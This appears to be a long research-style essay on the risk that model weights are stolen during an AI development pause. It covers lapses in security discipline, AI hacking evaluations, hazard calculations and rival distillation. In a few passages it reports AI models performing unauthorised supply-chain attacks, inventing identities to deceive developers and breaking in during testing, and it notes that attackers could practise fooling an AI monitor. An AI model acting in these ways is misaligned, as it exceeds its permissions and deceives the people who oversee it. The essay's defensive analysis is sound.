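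Developers can vet staff without excluding foreign researchers. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that they can adapt the plans that firms in other industries use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. It adds that the US administration has pledged to help companies vet employees. That help would be most useful before a hold begins, because a developer that wants to cut access on the first day must already know which 50 people to trust.

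## Whether security discipline and funding last

A developer that chooses its 50 custodians well still needs them to follow the rules for as long as the hold lasts. The hazard of theft could rise a little each month even if the developer changes no procedure, gives nobody new access and faces the same attackers. Staff may get used to skipping checks that have never caught anything, or miss the signs of an attack because real attacks are so rare. The developer may also spend less on guarding a model that earns nothing.

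Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects at an AI company during a pause. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons sites, airport and medical screening, and psychology laboratories.

### The missing checks at Minot

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA had come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely. The same can happen with any safety rule. People break it, nothing bad happens, and after a while they stop seeing this as a violation. A long pause gives staff many uneventful months in which to get used to breaking security rules.

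On 30 August 2007, US Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how. The crews were supposed to move two racks of missiles without warheads. Planners had swapped one rack for another, but the daily work documents kept listing the original, which still had its warheads. Four groups in turn should have checked the missiles' contents, and none did so properly. Senator Carl Levin, quoted in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008), said that more than 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the missiles were missing.

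The problems had built up over more than a decade. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started attaching the tow vehicle during it. They had once marked racks of unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones all round, but by 2007 the marking at Minot was a single sheet of paper. Some crew members no longer thought that "verify" on their checklist meant physically looking.

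Inspectors hadn't noticed these changes. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the inquiry, told senators that inspections had become increasingly limited in scope, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. His board also blamed a wider loss of attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War. It thought most of the individual changes, such as merging nuclear units into larger commands, had been made for good reasons, but that together they had gone too far.

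A second Pentagon group, the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, likewise describes a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline in its *Phase I Report*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that the task force went beyond fixing the problem and promoted nuclear weapons. That is a reason for some caution about the broad diagnosis of neglect, but the list of skipped checks doesn't depend on views on nuclear policy.

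Minot is a single case that became known because it went wrong, so a monthly rate can't be estimated from it. No one stole the missiles, but the crews' job was similar to guarding a held model, since they looked after something dangerous for years without expecting to use it. The case also shows that discipline doesn't fail everywhere at once. The convoy crew in Louisiana followed the procedure and found the warheads.

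### Watching for something that almost never happens

Even people who follow every rule can miss what they're looking for if it's rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

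Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who each looked for a tool in 1,400 pictures of everyday objects. This time, half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
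| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, rarity had no statistically significant effect. Many had apparently seen the tool but answered too quickly. An easy way to reopen alerts might similarly help a security analyst who closes one in a hurry.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people are more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, but not reliably worse at telling them from everything else. This reluctance grew more when participants learned after every picture whether they were right. Security analysts seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. The data also showed signs of publication bias, which would exaggerate it further.

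Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in trained staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

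Attempts to steal a particular model's weights may be far rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

This could matter for the slow thief in the earlier example, who needs 100 days to copy the weights and has a 37% chance of success if the daily chance of detection is 1%. Suppose the daily chance is 1% when staff miss 7% of the signs of theft. If they start to miss 30%, the daily chance of detection falls to 0.75%, and the thief's chance of success rises to 47%.

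These experiments don't show that attention keeps getting worse, though. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed nearly a third of rare targets in a session of about 80 minutes. If attention falls that quickly and then levels off, analysts will already be missing signs of theft before a pause begins. So the rare-target results are a better reason to assume a high hazard from the start than to expect it to grow year after year. Boredom might add a slower decline. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention, but it didn't follow anyone through years of watching the same system.

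Boredom doesn't affect network-monitoring software, but people usually decide what to do about its warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. Those warnings had nothing to do with theft, but a reviewer could make the same mistake with a warning about an intruder.

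### Paying to guard a model that earns nothing

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. It was known as one of the most secure sites in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. On 28 July that year, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the outside of the uranium storage building. One was an 82-year-old nun, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

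The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found many kinds of failure. A camera covering the place where the protesters broke in had been out of order for about six months. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall took them for maintenance workers, and one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. While equipment was broken, the site relied on stopgaps, such as sending someone to look when an alarm went off. A senior official thought too many stopgaps and false alarms might have made the guards complacent.

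Budget cuts may have contributed to the break-in at Y-12. In December 2011 the agency in charge told the site to plan for less security funding. The guard contractor then ended nightly patrols inside the site, reduced other patrols and later announced that it would cut 70 jobs, a plan it dropped after the break-in. Contractor officials blamed the budget, while officials at headquarters said the savings came mainly from new technology and changes to the site. The inquiry identified many other problems, so it's unclear from this case how much the cuts mattered.

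The inquiry also found that a security upgrade had temporarily weakened security. Maintenance workers had to install the $85 million upgrade without extra staff, so repairs to existing equipment fell behind. A developer that builds a more secure store for its model weights during a pause could similarly neglect maintenance of the one it's still using.

The pressure on an AI developer to cut its security budget would depend on the type of pause. In a unilateral pause, the developer loses customers to rivals that release better models, but still has to pay to guard the model it is holding back. In a coordinated pause, it can keep selling its older models without falling behind, so it has less reason to cut. In either case security is tempting to cut, because a year without a known theft doesn't show whether the defences were good or nobody capable attacked. Developers don't generally publish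 what they spend on protecting weights, so outsiders might not notice a cut.

### Staff and time that a pause frees

A pause could also improve security, because people who would have been building new products can work on defence. Anthropic reports that it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. Researchers also temporarily left training work to help with safeguards and security. OpenAI reportedly transferred a quarter of its production engineers in the same month that its first pause was announced.

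Anthropic announced its temporary staff transfer on 31 August, but the effort had begun in early April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The extra attention therefore lasted a few months, much less than a pause of several years. Anthropic was still training and selling models during this time, so the case shows that a company can find the staff without a full pause.

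Some security improvements could last much longer than the staff transfer that produced them. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Unlike a rule that someone must read logs every morning, that default keeps working without further work until someone makes an exception. If a pause frees staff for only a few months, they should probably spend the time on defences that need little daily effort.

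A stored model should also be simpler to guard than one in daily use. Anthropic said its April effort was partly a response to its growing use of AI agents and the pace at which it was adding infrastructure, which had made its systems harder to protect. A model that a few people use on a fixed set of machines would avoid much of that growth. But Y-12 also had a fixed store in a purpose-built building, and its staff still let the equipment around it decay, including a camera that broke down again within days of being repaired.

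### A hazard that grows by 3% a month

Slow erosion of security is hard to notice month to month, but it makes a large difference over several years. The table shows the cumulative probability of theft if an illustrative monthly hazard of 0.5% stays constant or grows by 3% a month. It also covers a pause that first improves security by 30%, and a developer that hires outside auditors once a year and fixes everything they find.

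| Monthly hazard | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 5.8% | 17% | 26% |
| Starts at 0.5%, grows by 3% a month | 6.9% | 27% | 56% |
| Starts at 0.35%, grows by 3% a month | 4.9% | 20% | 44% |
| Starts at 0.5%, grows by 3% a month, returns to 0.5% every year | 6.9% | 19% | 30% |

Over one year, erosion adds only about one percentage point to the risk of theft. Over five years it more than doubles the risk, because the monthly hazard rises to 2.9%. Even if security improves by 30% at the start, the monthly hazard is back to 0.5% after about a year, and after about two years the total risk is higher than if security had stayed the same throughout.

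The growth rate of 3% a month is a guess. It doubles the hazard in just under two years, which may be too pessimistic for a well-run site, since the habits at Minot took more than a decade to cause a known incident. But the break-in at Y-12 came less than eight months after the order to plan for lower funding. The hazard couldn't keep growing at this rate forever. It would reach about 35 times its starting level after ten years, but discipline can't get any worse once staff ignore the rules completely.

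### Finding the decline before a thief does

A developer's own reports are a poor way to detect a decline in its security. Y-12's physical security had received good reports since at least 2010, mostly based on the contractor's self-assessments. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the faults' combined effect. A review in May 2012, two months before the break-in, found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

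Tests that staff know about in advance aren't much better. A month after the break-in at Y-12, federal inspectors arrived to test the guards. One of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol vehicle, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). Managers had given the questions and answers to the officers due to take the test. The inspectors had sent it to the site's contractors to check for accuracy, partly because the government's staff there didn't know enough to check it themselves. The guards' employer denied any intention to cheat, but the inspector general found this hard to believe.

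A developer in a long pause should therefore let outsiders design the tests and run them without warning the people being tested. A few trusted people outside that group would have to know in advance, so that a staged theft doesn't cause a real emergency.

More frequent testing also makes a decline in security easier to detect. If outsiders stage 20 attempted thefts a year, a security team that misses 30% of them has an 89% chance of missing at least four. A team that misses 7% has only a 5% chance of missing that many, so four misses would be a clear warning. With five tests a year, the weaker team would have only a 47% chance of missing two or more, and its decline could easily go unnoticed.

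Frequent tests may also help people notice real attacks. Airports in many countries insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans and tell the screeners afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method on 102 students and found that it helped them detect more real targets. In another experiment, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so a developer that staged only phishing attacks might not get better at noticing a corrupt employee. The method may also be no better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve on having two people read every scan.

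Outsiders can also find a safeguard that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to cover conversations with contractors for eleven months, starting when Anthropic first deployed them. The gap was there from the start rather than the result of a safeguard weakening over time, and an auditor who checked only the written policy would have missed it. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office criticises Anthropic over break-ins by one of its models during testing, which went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

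Some warning signs are easy to track. A developer could record how long repairs are overdue, how many exceptions to the rules are in force, and how often the second person in a two-person check refuses a request. If that person hasn't refused anything for a year, or a check that used to take 45 minutes now takes ten, someone should find out why.

More inspections don't always improve security discipline. Three and a half years after the Minot incident, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's repairs and found progress but also serious remaining problems, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. The board still recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Before the incident, Air Force inspectors had sometimes asked a unit to prepare only one aircraft, so even far more frequent visits might not have shown them how crews usually handled the missiles.

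## Attack and defence tools that improve during the pause

The hazard of theft can change even if a developer's staff follow every rule for years, because AI keeps changing what attackers and defenders can do. In a unilateral pause, rivals keep training models that could help someone break in. A coordinated pause slows the development of such models, though attackers can still find new uses for existing ones. Defenders get better tools too, and a long pause could be fairly safe if those tools improve fast enough.

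### How quickly AI is getting better at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates how long various hacking tasks would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model can complete without help 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months and reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

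At 4.7 months per doubling, the task length would grow by about 5% during an 11-day pause, sixfold in a year and 200-fold in three years. At eight months per doubling, it would grow 23-fold in three years. AISI doesn't offer its trend as a forecast, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Still, new attack tools should matter very little in a short pause but could matter a lot in a unilateral pause of several years.

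AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. Luck could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. No one was defending either network.

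AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network that imitates a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of its scale, and AISI thinks the results support that rating.

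The test was easier than a real theft would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Any developer guarding a frontier model should have such a team.

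### Who gains most from better attack tools

The hazard of theft won't necessarily double each time the task length does. A top-priority state operation (OC5) already has a large, highly skilled staff, so AI may mainly make its work faster and cheaper. Weaker attackers have more to gain. RAND describes an OC2 attacker, usually a lone professional hacker, as having a budget of $10,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost, that would pay for about 60 attacks on a network like Zero Energy.

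That hacker can't simply buy those attacks today, because the public versions of the models have safeguards. But anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months on short hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A developer that began a two-year hold in December 2026 should therefore plan for many more capable attackers before the hold ended.

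The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost. A well-run developer should already have fixed most familiar weaknesses. But cheap, persistent attacks are a bigger problem in a long pause, because attackers can keep probing until someone makes a mistake.

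Developers also have less time to fix new flaws. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports an NCSC warning that attackers now need only days to develop a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and that AI could cut this to hours. Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that, on average, attackers now start exploiting a flaw seven days before the software maker releases a patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months before a patch was available could skew that average, so it may not describe the typical flaw.

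If attackers start seven days before the patch is released, a developer that takes 30 days to install it is exposed for 37 days, and one that installs it within hours is still exposed for seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's advice to deal with flaws within hours. This is easier for a developer that can switch off a held model without upsetting customers. Reducing the exposure during the remaining seven days requires finding the flaw before the attackers do, or giving the weights another layer of protection that the flaw doesn't affect.

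### What a coordinated pause would slow down

If all the leading developers stopped training, hacking ability would probably grow much more slowly, but it would still grow because attackers can get more out of an existing model by running it for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attack brought roughly the same improvement, with no sign of a limit. A state could get better attacks out of an old model, but each further improvement would take ten times as much computing power as the last. Over a pause of many years, cheaper chips and better software for directing the models would reduce the cost of an attack.

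The terms of the pause would also matter. The version of Mythos Preview that did better in May was an update to an existing model, and an agreement that banned only new models might allow similar updates. If developers of open-weight models didn't take part and the present gap persisted, their models would match the paused models' hacking ability within about four to seven months. The number of capable attackers could then rise sharply during the first year of a pause, even though the best models hadn't improved.

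### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The clearest evidence so far is for strengthening systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. On a larger scale, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws.

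Someone must still repair the flaws that AI finds. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier AI to look for flaws in the government's public code. The centre warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. None of these projects measured how much harder the systems became to break into, so they can't show whether defence is improving faster than attack.

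The software around a held model can stay small and fixed, so each successful repair leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. With AI constantly searching for flaws, the yearly risk from them could keep falling.

AI could also help programmers write verified code, which comes with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Such proofs take a lot of expert work, so they suit small programs best. A developer might start with the program that limits how much data can leave the weight store. The proof wouldn't protect the weights from a mistake in the specification, a tampered chip or a bribed custodian.

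Some AI safety researchers argue that powerful AI could make computer security much easier. A company can't afford to have a trusted expert watch everything its staff do, so it relies on broad permissions and occasional checks. An AI system could read every log, compare each request with the employee's job and ask for an explanation when something looked odd. If AI also did much of the routine work, fewer people would need access to the weights.

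The argument assumes that attackers can't fool the AI. An attacker with a copy of the monitoring model could practise in private until an attack went unnoticed. Custodians may also resent having a machine read everything they write, which would create another risk. Even so, a held model is one of the better places to try AI monitoring, because a developer would find it much easier to monitor 50 custodians closely than a whole company.

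### Using the held model as its own guard

The withheld model may be the developer's best tool for defending against theft. In a coordinated pause, it could remain better than any model available to attackers, who couldn't test their attacks against it unless they had already stolen it. In a unilateral pause, that lead would shrink as rivals released newer models, but the developer could also buy access to those models, as long as their safeguards allowed defensive work.

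The journalist Tom Quinn reported that Anthropic had suggested Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. At the same time, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a security-testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. This shows that a company can use a withheld model for defence, but every partner with access is another possible route for an attacker.

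A held model used to watch staff and networks has to be connected to them, and each connection makes it less isolated. The model may also be unreliable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and that in some cases it invented identities to deceive software developers. A model withheld because it exceeds its instructions is a poor choice for a job with access to the alarms. Plans for AI-run national cyber defences also need AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time, according to the news site FutureScot, and some of the necessary capabilities require more research.

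Some defensive jobs don't require a permanent connection. The developer could run the held model on an isolated machine for a few weeks to examine the code and design of the weight store, then have people check its findings and make the repairs. An older model with a better record could do the daily monitoring. The developer would give up some of the held model's ability but keep most of the isolation.

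### When the cumulative risk levels off

The cumulative probability of theft levels off below 100% if the area under the hazard curve stays finite however long the pause lasts. Suppose the monthly hazard starts at h and halves every H months. The total area is then h × H ÷ ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69, and the cumulative probability can never exceed:

1 − exp(−h × H ÷ ln 2)

If the hazard of theft starts at 1% a month and halves every 12 months, the cumulative probability of theft approaches 16% as the pause gets longer. The table compares this illustrative case with others that start at the same hazard.

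| Monthly hazard, starting at 1% | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 8% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 points never fall; the rest halves every year | 9% | 18% | 22% | 32% | Approaches 100% |
| Doubles in the first year, then halves every year | 16% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Stays at 1% | 11% | 30% | 45% | 70% | Approaches 100% |
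| Doubles every year | 16% | 70% | Over 99% | Almost 100% | Approaches 100% |

If the hazard halves every year, more than half of the total risk comes in the first year, and extending the pause from three years to ten adds less than two percentage points. A developer confident that the hazard would fall this fast would have little security reason to end a pause after three years. The hazard would have to halve about every seven months to keep the total risk below 10% for a pause of any length, or about every 15 months if it started at 0.5%.

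The second row is probably closer to what AI could achieve by repairing software. Better code does nothing about armed break-ins and very little about bribery. In the example, those threats add 0.2% a month, which doubles the ten-year risk from 16% to 32%. AI that monitored staff might reduce some of that added risk, but a long hold would still need guards, vetting and two-person rules.

The order in which attackers and defenders adopt new tools matters too. In the third row, attackers gain first and the hazard doubles for a year before defences start to catch up. The risk still levels off, but at 41%, because the first year adds more risk and leaves defenders with a higher hazard to bring down. Even if powerful AI eventually makes security much easier, a pause that starts before the defences are ready could be dangerous.

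Theft can also become almost certain eventually even if the hazard never stops falling. This happens if the hazard drops to half its starting level after one year, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. In practice this hardly matters, because the cumulative probability grows so slowly. Starting from a hazard of 1% a month, it would be 25% after ten years and would take more than 300 years to reach 50%.

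A developer can't observe its own hazard directly, so it might believe the risk is levelling off when it isn't. Even experts can overestimate how long a defence will last. Specialists from a security company helped to build Zero Energy and the NCSC helped to review its design, yet models broke in the first time AISI tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. A developer that designs a weight store to last five years is making a much bolder prediction. It could test that prediction by building a copy of the store without the real weights and attacking the copy with each new model it can obtain.

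## What stolen weights are worth as rivals catch up

A developer can attack a copy of its weight store to help judge how likely a theft is, but this doesn't show how much harm a theft would do. The harm depends on how soon the thief would have had an equally good model anyway. A rival that steals a model a week before finishing an equally good one gains a week, but if it steals the same model early in a ten-year coordinated pause, it may gain most of ten years.

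A convenient measure of what stolen weights are worth to a rival developer is how many months of catching up the theft saves. If a rival would need six months to build an equally capable model itself, its catch-up lag is six months, and stealing the weights today saves it that time.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from theft multiplies the chance of theft at each moment of the pause by the value of the weights at that moment, then adds up the results:

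Expected loss = ∫h(t) × S(t) × V(t) dt, from the start of the pause to the end

As before, h(t) is the hazard and S(t) is survival. V(t) is the number of months a theft at time t would save the rival. The formula includes S(t) because it counts only the first theft.

This example assumes a theft hazard of 0.02 a month and a rival six months behind. If the rival closes the gap steadily over six months of a unilateral pause, a theft on the first day saves it six months, a theft after two months saves four, and a theft after six months saves nothing. The expected loss is about 0.35 months of lead, or ten days. If a coordinated pause freezes the gap for three years, a theft saves the rival six months whenever it happens. The chance of theft over those three years is 51%, so the expected loss is about 3.1 months.

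| Length of pause | Chance of theft | Expected loss if the gap closes in six months | Expected loss if the gap stays at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 0.11 months | 0.12 months |
| 6 months | 11% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 21% | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 51% | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 70% | 0.35 | 4.2 |

Whether a pause stops rivals from catching up hardly matters in the first month. Over three years, the chance of theft is the same either way, but a pact that stops them from catching up makes the expected loss nine times as large and preserves their motive to steal.

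Theft takes little from the leader's lead in a unilateral pause because the leader is losing that lead anyway, and after six months it has none left. In a coordinated pause, the leader still has an average of 2.9 months of its six-month lead after three years, even allowing for theft, so the larger loss to theft doesn't make a coordinated pause worse for the leader.

The 3.1-month figure could also understate what a thief gains. A rival that kept to the pact would have to wait for the pause to end and then spend six months catching up, so stealing the model on the first day of a three-year pause would let it use the model 42 months early. If we measure the loss in months of earlier use, the expected loss in the coordinated case is about 13 months. In the unilateral case it is still 0.35 months, because the rival would have had an equally good model within six months.

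### How far behind the rivals are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general capability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A more recent comparison gives a slightly shorter lag for the leading open-weight model and a longer one for American open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

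AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that this range doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than any previous open-weight model on offensive hacking tasks but was far behind the leading American models.

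Chinese developers as a group, including those that keep their weights private, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The lag may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, suggested it could reach nine months, as the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to copy.

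All these figures probably understate the time a rival would need to match a held model. They start from the leader's public releases, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some open models may do worse on private tests because outside companies host them badly.

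*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking measures of the gap. The usual figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How much a thief saves depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast and much less certain.

Errors in estimating the lag can change the expected loss a lot. If the gap closes at a steady rate and the hazard of theft is 0.02 a month, a lag of four months gives an expected loss of 0.16 months, while a lag of eight gives 0.61. Doubling the lag almost quadruples the loss because the average theft saves the thieves twice as much time and they have twice as long to carry it out. If the gap is frozen, doubling the lag only doubles the loss.

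### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can catch up partly by distillation, the training on a model's answers that the House report described. This requires being able to ask the model questions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In April the White House accused mostly China-based groups of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

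That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and alleged that Moonshot AI had used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the advisory's details need checking, because it dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

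Rivals can't distill a model (train their own on its answers) if they can't query it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American models. The estimate is based mostly on computing power. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation seems to close half of that gap. ChinaTalk adds that followers also save money by copying proven methods and buying training data after its price has fallen.

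If these estimates are right, a hold makes the weights more valuable to steal. At the same illustrative hazard, and if the gap closes at a steady rate, the expected loss is 0.47 months for a seven-month lag and 1.8 months for a 14-month lag. Theft also becomes the only direct way to get the model's abilities, and a thief with the weights can distil from them without limit.

A unilateral pause could also slow rivals if it covered all the leading American developers. ChinaTalk argues that if those developers delayed their releases by six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. The expected loss would then lie between the two cases in the table. For example, if the pause halved the speed at which a rival closed a six-month gap, the expected loss would be 0.67 months rather than 0.35. If only one developer paused,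 Chinese laboratories could distil its competitors' models instead.

Beren (2026), whose company distils from other models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation matters less than this, because the copied data mostly gives training a good start and the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. China could also pay its own experts to write similar data, at a higher cost. If distillation does matter less, rivals would catch up with a held model sooner than ChinaTalk expects, and stolen weights would lose value faster.

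Even just knowing that a model exists can help rivals catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months. The paper says such spillovers are probably too small to close the gap with the leaders. Still, a developer that announces what a model it is holding back can do tells rivals which problems can be solved.

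Better defences against distillation may have a similar effect to a hold, even on released models. ChinaTalk reports an early finding by Anthropic that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a model has to show its code and actions even if it hides its reasoning. But if the measures hold up, rivals will lose a cheap and fairly safe way to catch up, and will have more reason to try to steal weights.

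### Why a close rival might not steal twice

In AI 2027, the scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies, China steals Agent-2, an AI model owned by a fictional American developer called OpenBrain, but does not steal that model's two successors. The authors considered a version with a second theft about as plausible as the version without one. They left the second theft out partly because OpenBrain could quickly make another theft slower and harder, and partly because China was by then only two or three months behind.

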